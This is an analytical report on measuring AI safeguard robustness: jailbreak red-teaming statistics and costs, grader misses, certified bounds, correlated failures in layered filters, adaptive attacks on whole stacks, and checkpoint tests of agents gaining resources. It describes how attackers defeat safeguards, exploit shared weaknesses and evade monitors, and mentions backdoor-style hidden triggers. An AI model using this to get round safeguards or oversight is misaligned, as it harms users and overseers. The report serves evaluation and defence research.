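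A model can still fail on individual requests when testers find no universal jailbreak. In a separate check without any attack, the researchers sent each request ten times. The automated grader counted at least one of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers as harmful for 1 of 36 technical cyber requests, and at least one of Grok 4.5's for 15 of 180 technical requests across all domains. A model that blocked every request would have ranked first, so the ranking gives little information about how useful a well-defended model remains.

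### What 1,000 failed attacks rule out

None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.3 percent of attacks drawn this way are universal jailbreaks. Each attack counts as one trial because the 40 replies to it in the first stage were used together to decide whether it was universal, even though that stage alone involved sending 40,000 prompts to each model.

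A limit of 0.3 percent still allows for many jailbreaks, because the components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. If the program were equally likely to draw any of them, the result would be consistent with up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The program also divided its attacks evenly among 23 basic approaches, or about 43 each, and 43 failures only limit the share of universal jailbreaks within an approach to about 7 percent. An attacker who happened to favour the right approach could therefore succeed much more often than the overall limit suggests.

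The 500 expert attacks cannot simply be added to the 1,000, because they come from a different source. Alone, they give a limit of 0.6 percent for attacks that this red-teamer would specify. They provide much less information about attacks another expert would choose, because one person's experience and blind spots shaped all 500 attacks.

The result does not show how well methods outside the toolkit would work. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target, although they consider these powerful. AISI's experts use adaptive attacks, so their unbroken record of success does not conflict with FAR.AI's clean results.

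Kaur's formula can be used to estimate roughly how little evidence those clean results provide about adaptive experts. FAR.AI reports results for seven models, including the earlier Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found universal jailbreaks in three. Suppose that experts like AISI's could break all seven, given time. FAR.AI's procedure would then have detected three of seven breakable systems, so *q*₁ would be about 43 percent. Even if *q*₀ were zero, a clean result would cut the odds that experts could break a new model by a factor of only 1.75. Seven models from four developers are a small and hardly independent sample, so the real factor could be quite different.

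### Successful attacks that the grader missed

Timm and colleagues used a grader that combined three automated scores, and their red-teamers checked it on 600 responses. After rechecking every disagreement, they found that the grader had missed 58 of 246 successful attacks (23.6 percent) but raised few false alarms (2.3 percent).

These misses make it harder for an attack to count as a universal jailbreak. If the grader misses 23.6 percent of successes for every attack, an attack has to succeed on about 98 percent of requests to be recorded at 75 percent. The problem is worse in biology, where the grader missed 20 of 60 successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would be recorded at about 67 percent on average and would usually not count as universal.

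This matters especially for the biology results, because the search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the four current models, so none of them can serve as a positive control in that domain. The expert search did find ten biological jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3, so an attack can meet the threshold, perhaps because the grader misses fewer answers to some attacks than to others. Still, the biology results are weaker evidence than those for the other four domains, where the same search found jailbreaks in both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

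The researchers argue that the misses do not affect the comparison between models, because the grader's miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7 percent) and Grok 4.3 (23.0 percent). They could not calculate a rate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, because people found no successful attacks among 100 random responses from each. That result limits the average success rate against those two models to about 3 percent, so the grader is unlikely to have missed hundreds of universal jailbreaks. It could still have missed a few, and both models are predecessors of the ones on the leaderboard.

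### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI also expresses robustness as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its headline figures are about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for the other two models. The Grok and Gemini figures are the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

Timm and colleagues also calculate what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend. The total is roughly the price per attempt, times the number of attacks tried before one works, times the number of attempts needed for each attack. They assume the attacker tries every attack on eight requests and drops the weak ones. Confirming that a remaining attack is reliable takes 103 requests, enough to tell a success rate of 75 percent from one of 85 percent with reasonable certainty. They raise the estimate if the successful attacks are near-copies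 of each other, because an attacker is less likely to find one cluster of similar attacks than any of the same number scattered widely.

The choice of calculation changes the estimated cost of an attack considerably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards in the cyber domain at $24. The more elaborate calculation gives $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the cheap screening step. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain in the announcement, but in the elaborate calculation it is the most expensive to break of the four domains where the search succeeded. The order of the models is much more stable. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting the researchers tried, and the search never broke the other two models.

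The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. But according to the full report, an attack needed to work in only one domain to count, and the search found no universal attack on Grok in biology.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound based on the rule of three, so the claimed gap of more than a hundredfold is between a simple average and a bound calculated in a different way. The bound is also hard to interpret because it is the same whether or not the attacker screens attacks first. By the published formula, screening should make the search up to 13 times cheaper when almost every attack fails the screen. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who doesn't screen, the lower bound for one who does could be as low as about $1,100.

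Timm and colleagues say that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95 percent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least the floor. But the floor is a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers will succeed sooner than average. If 0.3 percent of attacks are universal, an attacker needs 333 tries on average but has a 26 percent chance of success within the first 100. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

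### Effort before and after release

A developer who measures the effort needed to defeat safeguards before release wants to know how much attackers will need afterwards. AISI's published times and FAR.AI's prices don't compare the same system before and after release, so they can't directly show how the effort changes. There are reasons to expect either a fall or a rise.

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard can fall after release, most clearly because more people attack it. Suppose that each independent campaign has a 1 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A red team that runs 20 campaigns will probably find nothing, but that result would also be consistent with a chance as high as 14 percent per campaign. After release, 300 campaigns of the same quality have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If the person who succeeds publishes the method, everyone else needs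 only the time it takes to copy it.

Attackers working in parallel also achieve a first success sooner. If one expert needs 7 hours on average, with the same chance of success in any hour, 100 independent experts would have their first success after about 4 minutes on average. In practice every attack takes some minimum time, so the real time would be longer. Each expert would still need 7 hours on average, but one of them would defeat the safeguard much sooner after release than a reader might expect from the red team's result.

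Davies reports that over two years of testing, AISI's team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. Tools built for one model can also make the next easier to break, which is why FAR.AI could test four models with a single toolkit. A July estimate of the effort needed to break a safeguard may therefore be too high by December. AISI recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly after release, because new jailbreaks can make old results obsolete.

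Developers also gain some advantages after release, because they can block attacks they know of and ban suspicious accounts. If testers use accounts exempt from bans, the hours they take to defeat the safeguards understate the time an ordinary attacker would need. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which attackers find a weak point, give up, or attract enough attention for the developer to catch them.

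How much a repair helps depends on whether it removes the underlying weakness or only blocks the particular attack. Timm and colleagues say that developers patch widely circulated prompts, so exact copies tend to stop working, but new versions of the same idea can still succeed. If a developer repairs the reported attack and then publishes the original 7 hours, that figure describes the system before the repair. The repaired system might take 8 hours or 80, and the developer would have to run a new campaign to find out.

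The same problem arises when developers add up red-teaming hours across versions. Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the title of its paper on them includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". AISI's team reported attacks on the classifiers to Anthropic and helped fix the weaknesses. Anthropic described a successor version in 2026. Hours spent attacking one version are evidence about the next only if the changes left its strengths intact, and an update can create new weaknesses. Grok 4.5, for example, had no biological jailbreaks, down from ten in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

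Total hours also don't show how the work was divided. Three thousand hours could be one expert working full time for a year and a half, or 1,000 people trying for three hours each. If finding a universal jailbreak takes ten hours of uninterrupted work, the expert might find many while the 1,000 people find none. To predict what a determined group could do, a developer needs to know about the longest and best-equipped campaigns as well as the total hours.

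If several models can give the same dangerous help, an attacker only needs to break the one with the weakest safeguards. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 took far less effort to break than Claude Fable 5. Strong safeguards on one model therefore make the most difference when no other model can give the same help. AISI expects such a lead to be temporary, because the cost of developing a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, but the delay gives others time to prepare defences.

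## Mathematical proofs and certified bounds

Attackers can look for inputs that no tester has tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, so it holds whichever of those inputs an attacker picks. Researchers have begun to apply such proofs to language models and their filters, but they use words like "certified" for at least three different kinds of result.

A deterministic proof over a set of inputs shows that the safeguard works on every input in the set. A deterministic bound on the probability of bad outputs allows for occasional failures and gives a range that must contain the model's failure rate on one prompt. A statistical bound, such as the rule of three, also limits a failure rate, but it is calculated from random samples and holds only with a stated confidence.

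### Proving that a filter catches a whole region

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried the first kind of proof on three filters for toxic text, which they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each filter converts a text into a long list of numbers, *x*. Its last step calculates the score

σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The filter flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

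Nobody has precisely defined the set of all toxic texts, so the researchers defined a region of the filter's internal numbers instead. They ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each filter and drew a box around the resulting points, with a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate. The lowest score in a box is always at the corner where every coordinate with a positive weight has its lowest value and every coordinate with a negative weight has its highest. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

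For example, a filter might have two coordinates, weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = 0. If the first coordinate ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the proof succeeds. If the second coordinate could reach 3, the lowest sum would be −1 and the score 0.27, so the proof would fail.

The proof failed for every box, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. It was bound to fail for the boxes around all 10,000 texts, because each filter scored some of those texts far below its threshold, and a box that contains a missed text cannot pass. Simply running the filters on the same texts would have revealed the misses. A box can also fail because of a corner that no real text comes near, and the researchers cannot turn a failing corner back into text. Even a successful proof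 would have covered little for the largest filter, because its box contained only 23 percent of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the points and calculated what share of the fitted distribution each filter would flag. The table compares this share with an ordinary test on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

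| Filter | Share of fitted distribution flagged | Toxic texts flagged, of 100 | Harmless texts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 | 6 |

The first two columns of results are inconsistent, because a filter that caught only 80 percent of toxic texts would almost never catch 100 out of 100. The calculation is exact for the fitted curves, but the curves seem to describe real texts poorly. Lowering the threshold raises BERT's share to 100 percent, but the filter then flags 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

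Both methods check only the filter's last step. They provide no guarantee about how the earlier layers convert text into numbers, so an attacker could look for a toxic text whose numbers fall outside the region. The region also covers only the kind of harm in the example texts. Kezins and colleagues note that it gives no assurance about weapons or self-harm.

### Exploring the tree of possible answers

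*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on how often a model fails on a single prompt. It treats the possible answers as a tree, where each branch adds a fragment of text with a known probability. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path.

BEAVER always takes the most probable branch that it has not yet resolved. If the answer is unfinished, the software runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next fragments. If the answer is complete, a fixed program checks whether it breaks a rule, such as a ban on leaking certain email addresses. At any point, the answers found to break the rule have a total probability *F*, and the unresolved branches have a total probability *U*. The true failure rate must then satisfy

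*F* ≤ failure rate ≤ *F* + *U*

If BEAVER has found rule-breaking answers with a total probability of 5 percent and acceptable ones with a total of 60 percent, the remaining 35 percent is unresolved, so the failure rate is between 5 and 40 percent. This range needs no confidence level because the calculation involves no randomness. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch at a time can resolve every branch above a given probability with fewer model runs than BEAVER.

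The difficulty is the size of the tree. A vocabulary of 100,000 fragments allows 10¹⁶⁰ possible answers of 32 fragments, or about a sentence or two. The experiments therefore capped answers at 16 or 32 fragments. They tested five open models for three kinds of failure: leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. A prompt counted as safe if at least 90 percent of the model's answers to it followed the rule, and as risky otherwise. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, BEAVER classified 103 of 300 coding prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and could not classify the other 143.

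A "safe" prompt in this sense may still fail one time in ten. A tester could support the same claim at 95 percent confidence with 29 independent answers and no failures. To prove a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, BEAVER would have to resolve more than 99.99 percent of the probability, but on the toxicity prompts it left an average of 22 percent unresolved for Qwen3-4B. One reason is that the software saves memory by setting aside the least likely fragments at each step, up to 1 percent of the probability, and counting them as unresolved. Over 32 steps, this alone can leave 27 percent unresolved.

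On the toxicity task, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same limit on model runs. The sampling method added up the probabilities of the distinct answers it had drawn, and made no statistical inference from how many of them were toxic. The limit allowed about 78 full-length answers per prompt. If 60 of those were toxic, ordinary statistics would leave no reasonable doubt that the prompt produces toxic answers more than 10% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that BEAVER gets deterministic bounds efficiently, but not that it beats sampling in general.

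BEAVER is better suited to proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a few likely answers that break the rule are enough to raise the lower limit on the probability of a violation. Wadhwa and colleagues also applied it to a random sample of 300 prompts that wrapped requests for email addresses in adversarial instructions. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that, for each model tested, at least 42 percent of such prompts were risky. The statistical uncertainty comes from sampling the prompts, since BEAVER's result for each prompt is deterministic.

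Each bound applies to one set of model weights and to sampling at temperature 1. Like importance sampling, BEAVER needs access to the model's probabilities.

### Searching for harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree in a different order. They compare a model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to choose branches that seem likely to lead to harm. They add the probability of each harmful answer they find to a lower bound on the failure rate. The bound is valid even if the internal signal is misleading, because they use the signal only to choose which branches to search.

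In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers to a dangerous request within a budget of 1,000 generated fragments. This put the rate of harmful answers between zero and about 5 percent. With the same budget, guided search raised the lower bound to as much as 6 in 10 million, which still left the upper bound about 80,000 times higher.

The search doesn't lower the upper bound, because branches it has not explored may also contain harmful answers. The figure of 6 in 10 million is only the probability of the failures found so far, so reading it as an estimate of the failure rate would be a serious mistake. This lower bound also depends on the temperature setting. It was about 12 orders of magnitude smaller at 0.2 than at 1.0, although part of that difference may reflect how well the search worked. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version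 of the method, which identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER and could not certify any prompt as safe.

The definition of harm matters here too, because the guarantee covers only how often the model's answers meet it. In this experiment, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so an otherwise useless answer that mentioned one would raise the bound.

### Bounds on random conversations

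*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a statistical method for testing models in conversations. The method links prompts with related meanings in a graph, then uses random processes to draw conversations from it. The simplest process picks prompts independently, another follows links between related prompts, and the most advanced uses the conversation so far to move towards a harmful request. A language model judges the replies, and the Clopper-Pearson method turns the count of harmful conversations into lower and upper bounds on the probability that a conversation drawn this way is harmful.

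For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound on the share of cybercrime conversations that ended in harm was above 70 percent under one of these processes. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were among the safer models. These bounds are much more informative than a score on a fixed list of prompts, because they apply to every conversation the process could produce, weighted by how likely it is. But they describe an average, so they do not limit the success of an attacker who already knows a conversation that works.

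Other statistical certificates have the same limitation. *Lumos* (2025), a language for writing specifications of this kind, generates independent samples from whatever random process the user defines. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives an upper bound on the share of attacks a filter misses, but assumes the attacks are drawn independently from a fixed source.

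Bounds that apply to each turn separately also weaken over long conversations. If every turn has at least a 99 percent chance of being safe, whatever came before it, the guaranteed chance that all turns are safe falls to about 37 percent after 100 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes slowing this decline by grouping similar parts of a conversation and bounding the moves between groups.

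### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

Proof can also reduce the testing needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, consider a program proved not to fail outside a region of inputs that receives a share *w* of ordinary use. If the program fails on a share *p* of the inputs in that region, its overall failure rate is *w* × *p*. The tester needs to draw inputs only from that region, so by the rule of three, the number of failure-free runs needed to show an overall failure rate below τ with 95 percent confidence falls from 3/τ to 3*w*/τ.

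| Share of use left unproved | Clean runs needed for 1 in a billion |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | None |

One example is a small monitoring program that always reports "safe" for inputs below 50. An automated solver, a program that checks logical formulas, can prove this in one step. Inputs of 50 or more go through a calculation that the solver can't analyse, but they make up only 0.57 percent of use. Each test in that range is therefore worth about 175 tests on inputs drawn from ordinary use.

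Ray and Thakkar can do this because the text of a program divides its inputs into regions. Every input below 50 follows the same path, and the solver can analyze that path as a whole. They also assume a deterministic program and a finite set of whole-number inputs with a known distribution. Even so, proof alone was often not enough. Of the 601 small benchmark programs they started with, 126 remained after exclusions for unsupported features, errors and excessive running time. Their tool obtained an exact failure rate for 59 of the 126, and plain sampling gave a narrower interval than the tool on 62.

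A language model runs every request through the same enormous calculation, with no readable branch that sends all dangerous requests down one path. Kezins and colleagues explain that existing proof methods either take too long on such networks or give bounds too loose to be useful. Developers also don't know the distribution of requests and have no exact definition of harm. A tester could use BEAVER to resolve part of the answer tree and then sample the rest, but with 22 percent of the probability unresolved, this would cut the sampling by a factor of only about 4.5, even if the resolved part contained no failures.

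The saving also disappears when attackers choose the inputs. The proof still holds for every input it covers, so attackers will concentrate on inputs it doesn't cover. An uncovered region that makes up 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests could make up all of the attackers' requests, which would make *w* equal to 1.

Combining proofs with testing is more promising for the conventional software around a model than for the model itself. A developer might prove that the software never releases an answer before a safety filter has scored it, or that an AI agent cannot reach a particular database. Testers could then focus on whether the filter's scores are right, which nobody knows how to prove.

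### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of proof. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

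For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below 1 in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that the controller meets this limit for every patient and every pattern of meals that the model allows. Such a proof would connect the controller's behaviour to the harm itself, unlike a test of its outputs.

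A proof doesn't guarantee safety if its world model is wrong. If the model for an insulin pump leaves out the effect of an illness, the proof can be flawless and the patient can still be harmed. Supporters reply that the model can allow for a range of possibilities, and a monitor can switch to a simpler backup controller when events fall outside that range. This is a good answer for an insulin pump. But the wider the range, the harder it is to prove anything useful, and a chatbot's world model would have to include what people do with its answers.

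Specifications have a similar problem. Kezins and colleagues had no exact definition of toxicity, so they had to define it through examples. Assistance with a weapon is at least as hard to define, since the same fact can help a student or an attacker. Supporters answer that a system with a narrow task needs only a narrow specification, not a complete account of human values. Narrow specifications work for limits on blood sugar or power line load, but restricting a language model to a narrow task gives up the generality that makes it useful.

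Critics also doubt that anyone could verify a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write the models and proofs, and checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding one. An AI system could also write a simpler program for the task, and the verifier would check that program instead of the network. People would not have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, but they would still have to judge whether the world model and specification describe what they care about.

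The approach therefore looks most realistic for systems with limited tasks in well-understood settings. Applying it to a general chatbot would require a model of human behaviour and a definition of harm, neither of which exists.

### Claims that proof is impossible

Some researchers argue that no method could provide such guarantees for advanced AI. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that safe systems are almost impossible to find, check, train or store, and that training a system to be more capable tends to make it less safe. The paper assumes that advanced systems can implement any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, that a safe system must not cause a catastrophe on any input, and that society will tolerate less risk as systems become more powerful.

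The claim about checking has the clearest proof. For any logical formula with *m* variables, each true or false, we can build a system that takes values for the variables as input and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is safe on every input only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations. A method that could quickly verify every such system could therefore quickly solve TAUTOLOGY, a problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases.

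This result concerns a verifier that must work on every possible system. Engineers need to verify only the system they have, and they can design it to make verification easier. Wadhwa and colleagues mention a stronger result of this type, that no program can decide for every piece of code whether it is secure. Yet Ray and Thakkar's tool obtained exact answers for 59 programs.

The proof also covers only tolerances below 1 in 2ᵐ. For a tolerance of 1 in a billion, it applies to formulas with at most 29 variables, and a computer can check all 537 million combinations of those. The range of tolerances it covers shrinks as *m* grows, which contradicts Yao's argument that such tolerances are intractable for any sufficiently complex system. If the source of inputs is known, a tester could support the 1-in-a-billion limit with three billion runs without a failure, a large number but one that does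 not grow with the system's complexity. The difficulty remains for a guarantee that allows no failures at all, which is what is needed against an attacker who can search freely.

Yao's claim that safe systems are almost impossible to find is weaker. Yao argues that they take up zero volume among all possible settings of a network's parameters, so a random choice would never hit one. The proof treats a network's safety margin as a continuous function of its parameters. But if a network has more margin than it needs, continuity means that any small enough change leaves it safe, so the safe region has some volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 percent) met the safety limit. To argue that training will also miss the safe region, Yao assumes as an axiom that the region is extremely thin.

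Two of Yao's other results are sound but more modest. The first is that for any finite set of tests, some possible system passes them all and fails on an input outside the set. This does not show whether a particular developer's system would do so, or how likely that is. In the second, Yao describes a system whose harmful behaviour is tied to a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography. This result applies only if somebody has built such a trap into the model. Neither testing nor inspecting the finished model can then be expected to reveal it, so a developer would need evidence about who trained the model and how.

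## Whether several safeguards together can be trusted more than one

Tests of a practical length cannot show that one safeguard has a very low failure rate, and nobody knows how to prove that a filter's judgments are right. Developers therefore combine safeguards and hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs this approach, known as defence in depth, because no single technique guarantees enough safety. The weakness of defence in depth is that the safeguards may fail at the same time.

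### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two filters each miss 1 in 100 harmful requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 1 in 10,000, but if they miss the same requests, the pair still misses 1 in 100. Testing each filter separately can't distinguish these cases, because each filter's own failure rate is the same in both.

Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. Reliability engineers describe them with the beta factor, β, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls the standard treatment of common-cause failure. It is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other components. If each filter fails at rate *p*, then

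failure rate of the pair = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

The table uses a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each layer and assumes that a shared cause disables all of them.

| Share of failures in common | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,050 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If the layers share a tenth of their failures, a third layer hardly helps, and no number of similar layers can bring the combined failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction would lower the failure rate of two layers to about 1 in 1,700.

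### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Redundancy works well for hardware that wears out, because separate parts usually wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same does not follow for software, whose failures come from design mistakes. Engineers still hoped that teams writing programs separately would make different mistakes.

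Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and first had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

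Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on some tests, eight programs failed at once. If failures had been independent, the chance of even one such test among the million would have been less than 1 in 5,000, even if every program had failed as often as once in 100 tests. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

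The experiment covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. The researchers also counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different errors. Whether the errors are the same doesn't matter for layered safeguards, because a request gets through when every layer misses it, whatever the reasons.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already developed a theory of such coincidences. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. If programmers work independently, the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

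(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if they share no code. Suppose that 2 percent of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 in 100 inputs, but two programs fail together on 1 in 200, which is 50 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 expected if all their failures were independent.

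Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed with different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, so a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, a pair of programs can fail together as rarely as independence predicts, or even less often.

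### Why filters may share weaknesses

Many filters and monitors are themselves language models, trained on similar text and sometimes derived from the same base model, so they may well misclassify the same requests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes supporting evidence from a study of code, in which Nogueira and colleagues examined programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them achieved less than half of the expected gain in reliability. The study is a preprint and did not test safeguards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also describes a study which found that models' errors become more correlated as their capabilities rise, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself.

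Attackers also cause safeguards to fail together, because they search for requests that get past every layer. A low rate of joint failure in ordinary use therefore gives little assurance against attackers.

### Measured overlap between filters

Yang measured how often safeguards for AI agents miss the same dangerous actions. The test contained 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. A set of 174 fixed rules checked each action for suspicious text, and four language models judged it separately. The actions were written in advance, so no attacker adapted to the safeguards.

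Two of the language models each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 dangerous actions. If their failures had been independent, about 6 actions would have gotten past both models, but 29 did. The rules missed 13.4 percent, and 7 actions got past both the rules and one of these models, close to the 8 expected if their failures were independent.

To compare combinations, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate:

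equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate)/ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two language models above, this gives ln 0.052/ln 0.105, or about 1.3. An action referred to a human reviewer counts as missed in the table but as caught in the figures above.

| Combination | Missed together, of 560 | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 27 to 53 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
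| Four language models | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one language model | 7 to 14 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Rules and four language models | 2 | 2.8 |

Choosing language models from different companies brought no clear benefit. Combining rules with a language model worked better, although Yang could not establish that their failures were independent. On another team's test cases, where every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, the failures of such pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

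A layer can also be independent but weak. The rules had not been written to cover cloud services and similar systems, and they missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in one set that concerned them. Adding rules for that area cut their overall miss rate by a fifth but did not help the combined system, because other layers already caught nearly everything the new rules caught. A safeguard's own accuracy therefore does not show how much it adds to a stack.

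### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much safeguards' failures overlap when attackers adapt to each safeguard. They put seven safeguards around two small open models and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They distinguish three questions: whether attackers can get the same answers past each safeguard separately, whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often an attack succeeds against all the safeguards together.

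When the researchers attacked the safeguards separately on the less well-trained model, the results for six of the seven were correlated, with coefficients of 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. Much of the correlation between safeguards therefore came from differences in how readily the model answered each request, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Adjusting for these differences removed 71 percent of the correlation on this model but only 34 percent on the other model, which refused more readily.

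The combined safeguards did worse than the separate tests suggested. When the researchers attacked the six weaker safeguards separately, 47 percent of requests succeeded against every one. When they attacked all six together, 57 percent succeeded. Multiplying the six separate success rates predicts only 14 percent. Multiplying is especially misleading here because attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only 74 percent of the time, so the calculation counts the model's own refusals six times.

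Adding the seventh safeguard, a separate language model that checks prompts and answers, cut the success rate to 2 percent. This safeguard alone had a rate of 3 percent, so the other six added little that the test could detect. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, while the strongest safeguard alone refused 26. Against a different type of attack, that safeguard failed 19 percent of the time. The models were small and old, so these percentages may not apply to commercial systems.

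Combining safeguards can still help. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dangerous material from a model's training data and then added a safeguard that acts on the model's internal activity. The combination resisted two types of attack better than filtering alone. The two safeguards may plausibly fail in different ways, because filtering removes knowledge while the added safeguard disrupts its use.

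### Clean tests at each checkpoint

An AI agent may have to complete several steps before it can cause serious harm, such as acquiring resources and then setting up its own infrastructure. Testers can start the agent from a prepared state at each checkpoint and see whether it completes the next step. The record is clean if the agent never completes any of these steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record proves about an agent that can keep trying.

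Whether several safeguards together can be trusted more than one depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it must succeed at every step in a row. If it keeps the steps it has completed, it can work through them one by one. When each of *k* steps succeeds with a small probability *p*, the chance of finishing within a large number of attempts *B* is approximately *Bp*ᵏ if the agent must start over and (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*! if it keeps its progress, provided that finishing remains unlikely.

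In one published evaluation, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four steps of a task. From these results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts, each a single try at one step, an agent could make with 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of finishing the task stays below 1 percent. The answer is at least 169 if failures send the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. An attacker who could defeat safeguards one at a time and keep each gain would likewise need far fewer attempts than one who had to defeat them all in a single run.

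These calculations assume that the success rates measured at the checkpoints are upper limits for real use, whatever has happened earlier in the task. The clean record does not test this. Suppose an agent, because of some hidden condition, completes every step in 1 run out of 100 and none in the others. Separate tests of two steps would each find a success rate of 1 in 100. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both steps, but the agent completes both in 1 run out of 100.

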